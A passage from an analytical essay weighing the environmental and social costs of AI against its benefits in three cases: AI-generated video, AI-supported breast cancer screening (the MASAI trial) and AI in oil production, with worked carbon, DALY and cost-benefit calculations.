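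Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022) provides better evidence. In an experiment with about 2,000 US smartphone users, they paid some to cut their social media use and gave others a tool for setting their own time limits. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This makes hours watched a poor measure of benefit, though the other 69% may still be worthwhile and the study didn't examine AI clips in particular. If time is worth $15 an hour, a wasted minute costs 25 cents, as much as the carbon from about 12 clips.

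AI video can also change who earns a living from entertainment. 钛媒体's *AI视频爆发一年* describes a directing student in China who put off graduating to spend a year working with AI. His first AI film, about a bus driver in the age of self-driving vehicles, attracted nearly 100,000 likes. Brands then offered him advertising work at up to 1,000 yuan (about $140) per second of video.

His success can't show what happens to the average creator. CISAC, the international body for authors' societies, commissioned a study in 2024 that projected that generative AI would put 21% of audiovisual creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC wants AI companies to pay its members, so the forecast deserves some scepticism. Still, some loss of income is plausible, because people have limited time to watch videos, and advertisers who pay for AI clips may spend less on those that people film.

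Much of the income that human creators lose is a transfer to others rather than a loss to society, as it was for translators. Society would lose more if creators stopped making new work that viewers value and that developers need to train future models.

### Letting people choose

One response is to charge for the harm and let people decide which clips are worth it, so that officials don't have to judge their entertainment value. A carbon price of $200 a tonne would add 2 cents to the cost of a clip that emits 100 g. People would give up the clips that weren't worth the extra 2 cents to them.

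This approach has the advantage of treating equal damage equally, whether it comes from cartoons or a hospital's computers. If regulators instead stopped someone from making a clip they valued at 30 cents, the lost enjoyment would amount to $3,000 for every tonne of emissions avoided. Spending the same amount on emissions cuts that cost $200 a tonne would avoid 15 times as much.

The strongest objection is that what people buy depends on their income as well as their need. A rich person may pay $5 in computing costs for a birthday joke, while a small charity can't afford $5 to translate a clinic's leaflets. If value is measured by spending, the joke would count as more valuable. This matters more while computing power is scarce, because the joke and the leaflets then compete for the same chips.

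OpenAI closed Sora because it had too few chips and ranked entertainment near the bottom of its uses for them, much as some critics of AI would have done. But it moved the chips to customers who seemed likely to bring in more money, whether they were cancer researchers or advertising agencies.

A supporter of pricing can answer that governments should give the charity money, which it could spend on computing power, or on a translator if that would be better. This seems right as a general policy, but it only helps if the government provides the money. Similarly, letting people choose is a coherent policy if a carbon price charges them for the damage, but without that charge other people bear the damage. Most users of AI video currently pay no such charge.

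If most students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok, as the experiments on social media suggest, each student's decision to stay doesn't show that the group is better off. A 2-cent charge wouldn't get them to leave, and even a large tax might only make staying more expensive. They would need some way to decide together, such as a school rule or a limit on certain features of the feed.

### Putting public-interest uses first

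The alternative is to decide which uses deserve energy and computing power before people compete for those resources. In the 2026 working paper *Information is Physical*, Şimşek argues that regulators should ask whether each major use is worth the harm it does to the planet. He draws on a scheme by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, in which regulators would sort AI applications into classes of high, medium and low social usefulness. Each class would have its own cap on the energy and emissions of training and running the models.

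Medicine, employment, public administration and transport would usually be in the high-benefit class, and entertainment, marketing and advertising in the low-benefit class. Şimşek suggests also classing projects that verifiably reduce environmental damage as high-benefit and giving them more generous caps.

His second proposal would require large data centre operators to reserve a share of their AI chips, measured for example in hours of use, for independently certified public-interest projects, which might include climate modelling and public health research. He says the rule would need precise eligibility criteria and audits, and should support only work that wouldn't happen otherwise. He also wants operators to publish how much of their capacity goes to different kinds of use, which nobody outside the companies can currently work out.

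These proposals answer the objection about income, since a clinic would no longer have to outbid a rich person who wants a joke video. They also fit how societies already set priorities in a shortage. In a drought, a council may ban garden sprinklers even if some gardeners would pay more for water than a hospital would. Governments such as Singapore's also choose between data centre projects because land and power are limited.

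The case for priority is therefore strongest when there is a physical shortage and weakest when the aim is to cut emissions. If an operator moves 1,000 chips from cartoons to climate models, the chips use about as much electricity as before, so emissions fall only if there is also a limit on the total. Şimşek seems to accept this, since he wants the reserved capacity to fit within binding limits on energy and emissions.

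Ranking by sector also misplaces some uses. The hypothetical chatbot that lost benefit claimants $8.75 million a year would fall under public administration, a high-benefit class, while a private cat video that does 2 cents of damage would fall in the lowest class. Employment includes software that unfairly rejects job applicants, and marketing includes campaigns that persuade people to get vaccinated. An assessor therefore has to look at each particular use, but a regulator would not have time to do this for millions of them.

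People may disagree about which videos are frivolous, so it matters who decides. The Chinese student's film about the bus driver is both entertainment and a comment on automation. Officials might consider a video mocking their president a waste of electricity. Şimşek gives the example of OpenAI's plan to let verified adults generate erotica, which he expects to count as low-benefit and sometimes as harmful. He may be right about compulsive use, but many adults would say they can judge its benefits to them better than a regulator can. A housebound person might get more from an evening of silly videos than a manager gets from an AI summary of a meeting.

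Enforcing the caps could be intrusive as well. The same model can make a cartoon for a bored teenager and an animation for a biology class, so the provider would have to read the prompts or ask users to declare their purpose. Many users would presumably get around the caps by claiming that their cartoons were educational.

Hacker concedes that people will contest the classes, but he argues that a society with limited room for emissions has to decide how to use it, and should do so openly. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present distribution of computing power is neutral. It is less convincing as an argument against a carbon price, which also limits emissions but lets millions of people decide for themselves.

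Reserved capacity is easier to defend than caps on entertainment because it requires a list of uses that deserve a guarantee, without anyone having to declare the rest worthless. If the certifiers mistakenly leave out a good project, it can still buy computing power at the market price. Under a strict cap, people might not be able to make the video at all. The reserve could go wrong in other ways, for instance if a drug company relabelled computing it would have bought anyway, or if chips stood idle for lack of certified projects. An operator could keep the chips busy by letting other customers use the spare hours.

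Regulators could also reduce the footprint of these videos without judging whether they are amusing. Delavande and colleagues suggest that services offer a low-resolution preset, and the Carbon Trust wants providers to set a default number of steps that balances quality against energy. The formula for WAN2.1 implies that a 480p clip takes about a fifth of the energy of a 720p clip. Someone who generates 40 versions of a joke could make them at 480p and enlarge the one they want to keep.

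## Health gains against energy use: AI in breast cancer screening

Medicine would usually belong to the top class in a scheme like Hacker's, but that doesn't show that a particular medical use does any good. The evidence for AI in breast cancer screening is unusually strong. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (X-rays of the breast) read with or without AI. The group without AI provides a measured counterfactual, whereas most of the earlier cases relied on estimates.

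### How the AI sorted the scans

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may notice a tumour that the other misses. In the AI group studied by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7% of the total.

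The radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks showing suspicious areas, but only after looking at the unmarked images. They alone decided whether to recall a woman for more tests. Their instructions were to recall anyone in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the AI had obviously made a mistake, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

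| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening therefore found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) report in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* that radiologists at one Swedish hospital read about 29 examinations an hour. At that rate, using AI saved radiologists about 1,670 hours. Breast radiologists are scarce, so they probably have other patients waiting.

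The last row of the table, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, shows the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The AI group had 12% fewer, but *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the upper end of that interval falls just within this limit. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although the university promises "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

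The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%, so the upgrade may help most with cancers that radiologists already find.

### What the trial doesn't show about deaths

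The published results count cancers, not deaths, and two years is too short to see much difference in breast cancer mortality. The trial is probably also too small. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, a US modelling study by Andersen, Kunst and Richman, estimates that AI would prevent 0.13 deaths per 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. At that rate, AI would prevent about seven deaths among the 53,043 women in the trial's AI group over a lifetime of screening, but the trial covered only one round.

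The gap in total diagnoses is more worrying. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Chance could explain some of the 65 extra diagnoses. The rest are either cancers that would have appeared later, where early detection may save lives, or cancers that would never have caused trouble. Finding the second kind is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment with no benefit.

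Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists in the AI group found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6 in the other group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I cancers, which usually grow slowly (100 against 67). An expert panel writes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra detections suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That seems plausible for many of them, but nobody yet knows how many. If the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, fewer women in its group should have cancer at later screenings.

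Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This difference doesn't establish a health gain either, because detecting a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a deadly one.

### The AI's share of a screening visit

Nobody seems to have published the energy use of a commercial mammography AI. Thomson, Perdomo-Lampignano and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the environmental sustainability of AI in radiology*, screened 4,449 records and found only six studies that measured an environmental effect. All six concerned models designed to be efficient, and none compared care that used AI with ordinary care.

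A model that reads lung scans offers a rough guide to the energy AI might use in breast cancer screening. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) reports that training the model took about 720 kWh and emitted 288 kg of CO2, and that a 2019 laptop needs 13.8 seconds to process a scan. If the laptop draws 100 watts, each scan uses about 0.4 watt-hours. Mammography software may need more, since each examination has at least four detailed images.

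For *Energy consumption of standard and contrast-enhanced mammography*, Rossini, Lockey and colleagues (2026) metered the electricity use of three scanners at a breast clinic, including the model used in MASAI. The table converts electricity to emissions at the US average of 0.41 kg per kWh.

| Part of one visit | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| AI reading (estimate from the lung model) | 0.0004 kWh | 0.2 g |
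| Radiologist's computer, one reading (estimate) | 0.005 kWh | 2 g |
| Scanner while taking the images | 0.05 kWh | 20 g |
| Scanner including standby | 0.57 kWh | 240 g |
| Room (estimate) | 0.6 kWh | 260 g |
| 10 km by car | – | 1,700 g |
| 40 km by car | – | 6,800 g |

The computer and room figures use Europe Economics' numbers for an office and assume a 30-square-metre room and 16 patients a day. They leave out gas heating and the construction of the building. The first five rows would be lower in Sweden, where electricity is much cleaner than in the United States. The last row comes from *Sustainability in radiation oncology*, which estimates 6.79 kg of CO2 per visit for patients travelling to German breast radiotherapy centres. Screening clinics are probably closer to home, so the table also includes a 10 km row. Travel also seems to account for most of the emissions in *Quantifying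 the carbon footprint of clinical trials*, where patients' travel and assessments made up 61 of the 89 tonnes emitted by a breast cancer trial with yearly mammograms.

Even if the estimate of the AI's emissions were a hundred times too low, the AI would still emit less than the scanner does while taking the images. The scanner uses over 90% of its electricity on standby, so a clinic that wants to save energy should start by switching it off at night.

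However, AI changes only the number of readings and recalls, not the scanner, the room or the first trip. AI saved nearly one reading per woman. That would save about 2 g if the radiologist's computer is then switched off, but nothing if the radiologist uses it for another patient. The AI group also had 83 more recalls. If each one meant a 40 km drive, the extra travel came to about 10 g per woman screened, far more than the estimate for the software.

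Choosing a less accurate model to save electricity would therefore make little sense, and it may not be necessary. *Energy and Performance Benchmarking of Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Detection* (Garrab and Achour, 2026) tested seven models on ultrasound and tissue images. On the ultrasound images, the model that ranked first on four of the five performance measures had some of the lowest emissions. On the tissue images, the least accurate model had the highest emissions. The datasets were small, though, and included no mammograms.

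In other kinds of imaging, AI might save more energy than it uses. *Reduced environmental impact in body CT imaging with deep learning reconstruction* reports 3.49 kWh per examination on CT scanners that use AI to build the image, against 5.33 kWh on scanners without it. The study compared different scanners, so the AI may not account for all of the difference.

### Converting emissions into healthy years

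A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Life-cycle assessors can also express climate damage in DALYs, so they can compare it directly with the health gained from screening.

To convert emissions into harm to health, the assessor first adds them up in CO2e. A climate model then estimates how much extra warming they cause, and finally a health model estimates the harm from that warming. *Potential impacts to human health from climate change* lists malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and floods among the harms. Each death counts as the years of life lost, and each year lived with an illness counts as a fraction of a year lost.

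*The carbon footprint of external beam radiotherapy* uses a published factor of 80 tonnes of CO2e per DALY, or about six and a half minutes of healthy life lost per kilogram. The factor comes from ReCiPe, a widely used life-cycle method, and belongs to a scenario in which a healthy year lost 500 years from now matters as much as one lost today. A shorter time horizon would give fewer DALYs per tonne, so this choice raises the estimated harm from the AI's emissions.

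On the benefit side, each healthy year gained through screening counts as one DALY avoided. Health economists more often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. The two units differ in detail but are close enough for this purpose. *Human health benefit and burden of the schizophrenia health care pathway* adds the patients' DALYs to the environmental ones to get a net figure.

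This example makes two assumptions about 1,000 examinations. The first is that the AI emits 10 g for each, over 60 times the laptop estimate, to allow for servers, manufacturing and training. The second is that earlier detection gains 0.1 healthy years in total, which is not a result of the MASAI trial.

climate harm = 10 kg ÷ 80,000 kg per DALY = 0.000125 DALYs

net effect = 0.000125 − 0.1 = −0.099875 DALYs

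The minus sign means that less healthy life is lost overall. The health gain is 800 times the climate harm, and the sign changes only if the gain falls below 0.000125 years, which is just over an hour of healthy life shared among 1,000 women. The break-even point rises if the assessor counts more of the consequences:

| Emissions counted | Per 1,000 examinations | Break-even health gain |
|---|---|---|
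| AI only | 10 kg | 1.1 hours |
| Plus travel for extra recalls | 20 kg | 2.2 hours |
| Plus travel for radiotherapy for every extra cancer | 280 kg | 31 hours |

The last row is based on an assumed 27 visits of 40 km each, all counted as additional travel, although many of the women would have needed treatment later anyway. Even so, the assumed gain of 0.1 years, or 876 hours, is 28 times the break-even point. If only the AI's own emissions are counted, they would have to reach 8 kg per examination to cancel the gain, which is more than the 40 km drive emits.

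Published models suggest that the gain could be larger than 0.1 QALYs per 1,000 examinations. Lyth and colleagues' estimate comes to 0.64, and Andersen and colleagues' to a little under 0.2. Carbon emissions are not a convincing argument against this use of AI.

### What else the money could buy

Cost-effectiveness analysis divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings, usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Unlike cost-benefit analysis, it doesn't require a dollar value for health until someone decides whether the ratio is good enough.

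Lyth and colleagues conclude that AI gains 10.8 quality-adjusted life years and saves €59,320 per 1,000 women screened from age 40 to 74. The saving comes from treating fewer advanced cancers. Radiologists also do fewer readings, which saves €20,703, but the AI licence costs €20,840.

That result depends on the optimistic assumption that every extra cancer AI finds would otherwise have appeared between screenings, so interval cancers fall by about half. The MASAI trial found a fall of 12%, and a fall of half lies outside its confidence interval. The assumption also rules out overdiagnosis. Reducing the health gain in proportion to the trial's smaller fall in interval cancers, a crude adjustment, would put it under 3 QALYs.

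Andersen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for the United States, modelling a different AI product added to 3D mammography. Adding AI gains 3.09 QALYs per 1,000 women and costs an extra $936,430, or $303,279 per QALY. In 98% of their simulations, it is not cost-effective at a threshold of $100,000 per QALY. The main objection is the price, so a cheaper licence could reverse the result.

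If the health system could gain a QALY elsewhere for $100,000, the same $936,430 would buy 9.4 QALYs, so spending it on AI would mean a net loss of about 6.3. At 10 g per examination, the emissions from all those screenings would cause a loss of about 0.002 DALYs. Overpaying for the software would therefore do about 3,000 times as much harm to health as the emissions from running it. A net DALY figure that includes only patients and emissions leaves out the health lost by overpaying.

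The two fields also value health differently. At $200 a tonne, the 80 tonnes that cause the loss of one healthy year would be valued at $16,000, far below the $100,000 threshold. Much of the gap probably comes from counting 500 years of damage without discounting.

Cost-effectiveness also depends on how much of the reading AI takes over. In one of Lyth and colleagues' scenarios, AI alone reads the low-risk scans and one radiologist reads the rest. Screening then costs €29,376 less than without AI, but the health gain falls from 10.8 to 5.2 QALYs. An earlier British analysis, which Lyth and colleagues describe as very conservative, found that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI would save money but lose some health. Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026) modelled a national programme in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*. According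 to MIMS's *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?*, they preferred AI that assists radiologists to fully automated reading, which might find more cancers but would cost more.

### What a healthy year leaves out

Overdiagnosis could turn the net benefit into a net harm much more easily than carbon emissions could. In Lyth and colleagues' model, a woman with a stage I cancer loses 0.018 of a healthy year in each of the nine years after diagnosis, or about 0.16 in total. MASAI found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women. If 0.6 of those 1.4 cancers were harmless, and each woman treated for one lost 0.16 healthy years, overtreatment would cancel the assumed gain of 0.1 healthy years. An assessor can subtract this harm only if they know how many women are overtreated. According to ISPOR's summary of *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer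 Screening*, AI finds 21% more non-invasive cancers in the US model, which adds to costs without improving health.

DALYs don't measure privacy. Developers need many mammograms to train these systems, and a woman may object to a company using hers even if it doesn't harm her health. In MASAI, the ethics authority waived written consent, but women received information about the trial and could opt out, which 172 did.

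Privacy also makes it harder to check whether the AI works equally well for everyone. Gommers and colleagues found that the improvement in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. But the trial has no data on race or ethnicity, because Swedish clinics don't routinely record them for privacy reasons, even though up to 35% of the women eligible for screening had an immigrant background. If the AI missed more cancers in one racial or ethnic group, a large enough gain among other women would hide this in the overall results. A health service could require a minimum level of accuracy for every group, but it would first need a way to identify the groups.

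The total also combines the health of different people. The women who gain are in Sweden, while malnutrition, malaria and floods mostly harm people in poorer countries, many of them not yet born. A ratio of 800 to 1 doesn't compensate the people harmed, and someone who thinks the two harms can't be measured on the same scale would reject the ratio.

In this case the health service could avoid most of the problem by paying for emissions cuts elsewhere. At $200 a tonne, offsetting the 10 kg from 1,000 examinations would cost $2. The health service can't make up for overdiagnosis in a similar way, because doctors can't tell which of the women they treated didn't need treatment.

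## When AI raises output: oil production and the world economy

In breast cancer screening, the AI's own emissions were too small to affect the result. They are probably minor in oil production too, because burning the oil that AI helps companies extract releases far more carbon than running the software. In Scientific American's *AI's Climate Impact Goes beyond Its Emissions*, the computer scientist David Rolnick compares AI to a hammer, whose impact depends mostly on what people hit with it.

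The magazine gives an example from 2019, when ExxonMobil agreed to use Microsoft's cloud services and expected them to raise its production by 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning a barrel of oil emits roughly 430 kg of CO2, so the extra oil would emit about 21,500 tonnes a day. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, emitted about 500 tonnes. ExxonMobil's figure was a forecast, and only some of the cloud services relied on AI. But even if AI accounted for just a fortieth of the extra oil, burning that part would emit about as much each day as training GPT-3 did in total.

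### Finding, drilling and pumping

Survey crews look for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes from the layers of rock. AI helps geologists use these recordings to find formations that might contain oil or gas, so companies drill fewer dry wells. S&P Global's *Oil companies race for AI edge in upstream projects* reported in July 2025 that AI was already shortening exploration by weeks.

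Engineers then simulate how oil, gas and water move through the rock, and use the results to decide where to drill. Service companies such as SLB and Halliburton use AI to guide drilling and place wells. Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, is working with SLB to use AI across 120 rigs, and aims to produce five million barrels a day by 2027 (The National's *Adnoc and SLB to use AI to cut workload across 120 rigs* (2026)). Once a well is running, AI can predict when equipment will fail.

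Some uses of AI reduce emissions, such as searching satellite data for methane leaks. According to Oil Review Middle East's *Transforming oil and gas operations with AI*, leaks cause about a fifth of the methane emissions from oil and gas operations, and companies can usually repair them quickly. Leak detection and exploration are different uses, so an assessor should judge them separately even if one company buys both from the same supplier.

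The oil industry relied on computers long before the current AI boom. *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), counts 11 oil and gas supercomputers among the world's 500 fastest in 2000 and 24 in 2024. This long use of computers makes it hard to tell how much of any gain comes from AI rather than older software.

### An old estimate of lower costs

Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, argue that the debate about AI and the environment has concentrated on the footprint of AI systems and on uses that help the environment, and has missed the uses that harm it, intentionally or not. They call these uses "AI against sustainability", and their examples include oil extraction, deep-sea mining and targeted advertising. Polluting industries can use AI to become more efficient, just as clean ones can.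 The gap seems real, since a review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues found no study that explicitly addressed such uses in sectors such as fossil fuels.

To show that the gains could be large, Kunkel and colleagues cite "industry analysis" suggesting that AI and digitalisation can cut upstream costs, the costs of finding and extracting oil and gas, by 10–20%. Their reference leads to the IEA's 2017 report *Digitalisation and Energy*, which covers digital technologies in general, including sensors, better processing of seismic data and better reservoir models. It mentions AI only as something the industry would use more in the future. The 10–20% is therefore a 2017 projection for digital technology, not a measurement from companies using AI. The same report estimated that digital technologies could increase the world's recoverable oil and gas by about 5%.

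Newer estimates are in the same range or higher, though they cover different costs. The IEA now thinks AI could cut the cost of a new deepwater project by up to 10%, as Oil Review Middle East reports. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the cost of drilling new US wells by about 30% and add 10 to 30 billion barrels to the country's recoverable oil, according to IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids*.

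These are all forecasts. In *Counting own goals*, Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra (2026) describe two companies where digital technology coincided with more fossil fuel production, but they state that two examples can't establish a general causal link. They also say the actual effects of AI investment can't be assessed yet. AI probably lowers the cost of oil, but the size of the reduction is still a guess.

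### Cleaner barrels, higher emissions

AI can make each barrel of oil cleaner to produce and still increase total emissions. Suppose a field produces 100,000 barrels a year. Producing a barrel emits 50 kg of CO2, and burning it emits 430 kg. AI then cuts production emissions by 5% per barrel and raises output by 3%.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Barrels | 100,000 | 103,000 |
| Production emissions per barrel | 50 kg | 47.5 kg |
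| Total production emissions | 5,000 tonnes | 4,890 tonnes |
| Emissions from burning the oil | 43,000 tonnes | 44,290 tonnes |
| All emissions | 48,000 tonnes | 49,180 tonnes |

With output unchanged, AI would have saved 250 tonnes. Instead, emissions rise by about 1,180 tonnes, a rebound effect that cancels the expected saving several times over. Even a 0.6% rise in output would cancel the saving, because burning each extra barrel emits 430 kg, which the AI does not reduce.

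The field's operator could still truthfully report lower emissions, since production emissions fell by 2% overall and 5% per barrel. In Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026), a spokesperson for the American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil trade group, similarly said that the industry as a whole produces more energy "while reducing emissions". That may well be true of the industry's own operations, but it doesn't show that total emissions have fallen.

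Kunkel and colleagues want stricter reporting rules that include emissions further down the supply chain, so that an AI company would have to report the emissions its customers cause by using its products. They also recommend voluntary industry commitments, though they acknowledge the risk of greenwashing.

Many oil companies will probably use efficiency gains to produce more, though they don't have to. Two experts interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, expected AI to raise production more than it reduces emissions. Two interviews are weak evidence, but Adnoc's production target is consistent with what the experts expected.

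### If other producers sell less

An oil company could reply that its extra barrels merely replace someone else's. The 3,000 extra barrels lower the price of oil slightly. Buyers then use a little more oil, and other producers pump a little less because it has become less profitable. Each barrel that other producers don't sell avoids 480 kg of emissions, if their oil is like the field's before AI. The total change in tonnes is therefore

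1,182.5 − 1,440 × share of the extra barrels that replace other oil

If none of the extra barrels replace other oil, emissions rise by about 1,180 tonnes. If half do, emissions rise by about 460 tonnes, and if all do, emissions fall by about 260 tonnes. Emissions stay the same if 82% of the extra barrels replace other oil.

If buyers and other producers respond equally strongly to the lower price, half of the extra barrels replace other oil. For that share to reach 82%, other producers would have to respond between four and five times as strongly as buyers. This could happen if, for example, a group of exporting countries cut production to keep the price up. But oil that other producers leave in the ground this year may still be sold later.

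The reply is reasonable for one field but much weaker for the whole industry. If every producer adopts AI, they can't all replace each other's oil, so the extra supply has to displace other energy or add to total consumption. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models a 1% rise in the productivity of fossil energy production. In the model, the price of fossil energy falls by about 0.9% and its use in production rises by more than 1%. Renewable energy use also rises slightly because the economy grows, but lower prices make renewables less profitable to build.

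A study in *npj Climate Action*, led by Holly Alpine and Will Alpine, applies a model of the world economy to AI. TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) reports that emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in scenarios where AI made both fossil fuels and renewables more productive. Axios puts this at three to 13 times the IEA's estimate of current data centre emissions. Emissions fell only in scenarios where AI brought no gains to fossil fuels.

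The two lead authors are former Microsoft employees who founded a campaign against such uses of AI, so they have a stake in the result. Their model also leaves out clean-energy breakthroughs that AI might bring, such as fusion or long-duration storage. One of their advisers, Michael Lazarus, told Axios he didn't know how anyone would model those. The omission seems fair, but it means the study can't rule out that AI will eventually reduce emissions.

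### What the extra barrels are worth

The damage has to be weighed against the economic gains. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel, and AI cuts the field's costs by 10%, from $40 to $36 a barrel. The table's figures are based on a carbon value of $200 a tonne, no carbon tax, and none of the extra barrels replacing other oil.

| | Barrels the field would have produced anyway | Extra barrels |
|---|---|---|
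| Economic gain | 100,000 × $4 = $400,000 | 3,000 × $34 = $102,000 |
| Carbon | 250 tonnes less = +$50,000 | 1,432.5 tonnes more = −$286,500 |
| Net effect | +$450,000 | −$184,500 |

The AI passes a cost-benefit test with a net gain of $265,500, and would pass at any carbon cost below about $425 a tonne. But the whole gain comes from producing the same oil more cheaply and cleanly, and the extra barrels do more harm than good. Even if half of them replaced other oil that would barely have made a profit, they would still cause a net loss of about $40,000.

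An assessor who reported only the total would miss a better option, which is to use the AI without raising output. The operator has no reason to choose this, because the extra barrels earn it $102,000 and other people bear the $286,500 of damage. A carbon tax would change that by making leak detection more profitable and extra barrels less profitable, without requiring officials to rank the uses of AI.

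### Adding AI to a climate-economy model

AI could also raise emissions by making the whole economy grow faster. Ye and colleagues studied this by adding AI to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. In DICE, economic output causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces output. The damage grows with the square of the warming, so 3°C of warming reduces output by 3.1% and 4.5°C reduces it by 7%.

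AI enters the model in several ways:

- It speeds up innovation and automates tasks, which makes the economy larger. A larger economy emits more.
- It needs data centres and other capital that emits more per dollar than ordinary capital.
- Its applications cut emissions across the economy, by about 3 billion tonnes in 2035 and by at most 10% in the long run.
- It helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings, so the same warming does less damage.

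The 3 billion tonnes is a compromise between an IEA estimate of 1.4 billion and the more optimistic 3.2 to 5.4 billion described in LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*.

Nobody knows how much AI will accelerate growth, so Ye and colleagues model two paths. On the first, AI resembles earlier information technology, and they use a cautious figure for productivity, half of an already low estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. On the second, AI resembles an industrial revolution and more than doubles the growth rate. Both paths assume weak climate policy, with an average carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year.

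| | DICE without the AI extension | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output per person, 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes of CO2 | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| – added by computing | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| – added by a larger economy | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| – saved by AI applications | – | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
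| Gain from AI, as a share of consumption | – | 7.6% | 87.2% |
| Climate cost of AI, as a share of consumption | – | 1.6% | 23.2% |
| Share of the gain that climate costs offset | – | about a fifth | about a quarter |

AI therefore adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 on the slower path and 0.8°C on the faster one. The 0.1°C looks small partly because the table stops in 2100. If policy gets no stronger, warming eventually peaks at 5.4°C without the AI extension, 6.4°C on the slower path and 6.9°C on the faster one.

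The gains and costs are measured as permanent changes in consumption, so a gain of 7.6% means that AI is worth as much as raising consumption by 7.6% forever. On either path, people end up better off on average even after the climate damage. To avoid adding to emissions, AI applications would have to cut the carbon emitted per dollar of output by about 28% on the slower path and 90% on the faster one. Ye and colleagues consider this very difficult, and probably unrealistic on the faster path.

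A different model also links faster growth to more warming. MIT Sloan reports that when John Sterman used the En-ROADS climate simulator to model AI eventually raising world output by 25%, warming in 2100 rose from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

Climate policy makes far more difference than the choice between the two paths. With an optimal carbon tax, which charges for the damage done by each extra tonne emitted, climate costs offset only 3.64% of AI's gains on the slower path and 1.14% on the faster one. The share is smaller on the faster path only because the gain is so large. The remaining climate cost is higher there, at 0.99% of consumption against 0.28% on the slower path.

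In the model, the carbon tax limits the damage from warming and so protects the future income that makes AI worth investing in, which is why it doesn't discourage that investment. The result supports taxing carbon but not approving every use of AI, since climate costs cancel a fifth or a quarter of the gain if climate policy stays weak.

### Why growth changes the value of future damage

These results depend on how much a loss in 2100 matters today. Discounting, which nearly tripled the EPA's carbon price between its highest rate and its lowest, has two separate justifications. The first is impatience, or the idea that welfare counts for less simply because it comes later. The second is that people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists combine them in one formula:

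discount rate = impatience + (weight on being richer × growth rate)

Ye and colleagues use the average values that economists recommended in a survey, 1.1% for impatience and 1.35 for the weight. With growth of 1.8% a year, the discount rate is 1.1% + 1.35 × 1.8%, or about 3.5%. Faster growth affects the result in two ways, by making the future economy larger and by making each dollar lost in it count for less.

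A simplified example illustrates the size of the effect. A person earns $10,000 today, and warming costs their descendant 1% of income in a hundred years. The growth rate is constant in this example but changes over time in the model.

| Growth rate | Descendant's income | Loss | Discount rate | Value of the loss today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | $59,500 | $595 | 3.5% | $18.50 |
| 2.1% | $79,900 | $799 | 3.9% | $16.80 |
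| 4.1% | $556,000 | $5,560 | 6.6% | $9.00 |

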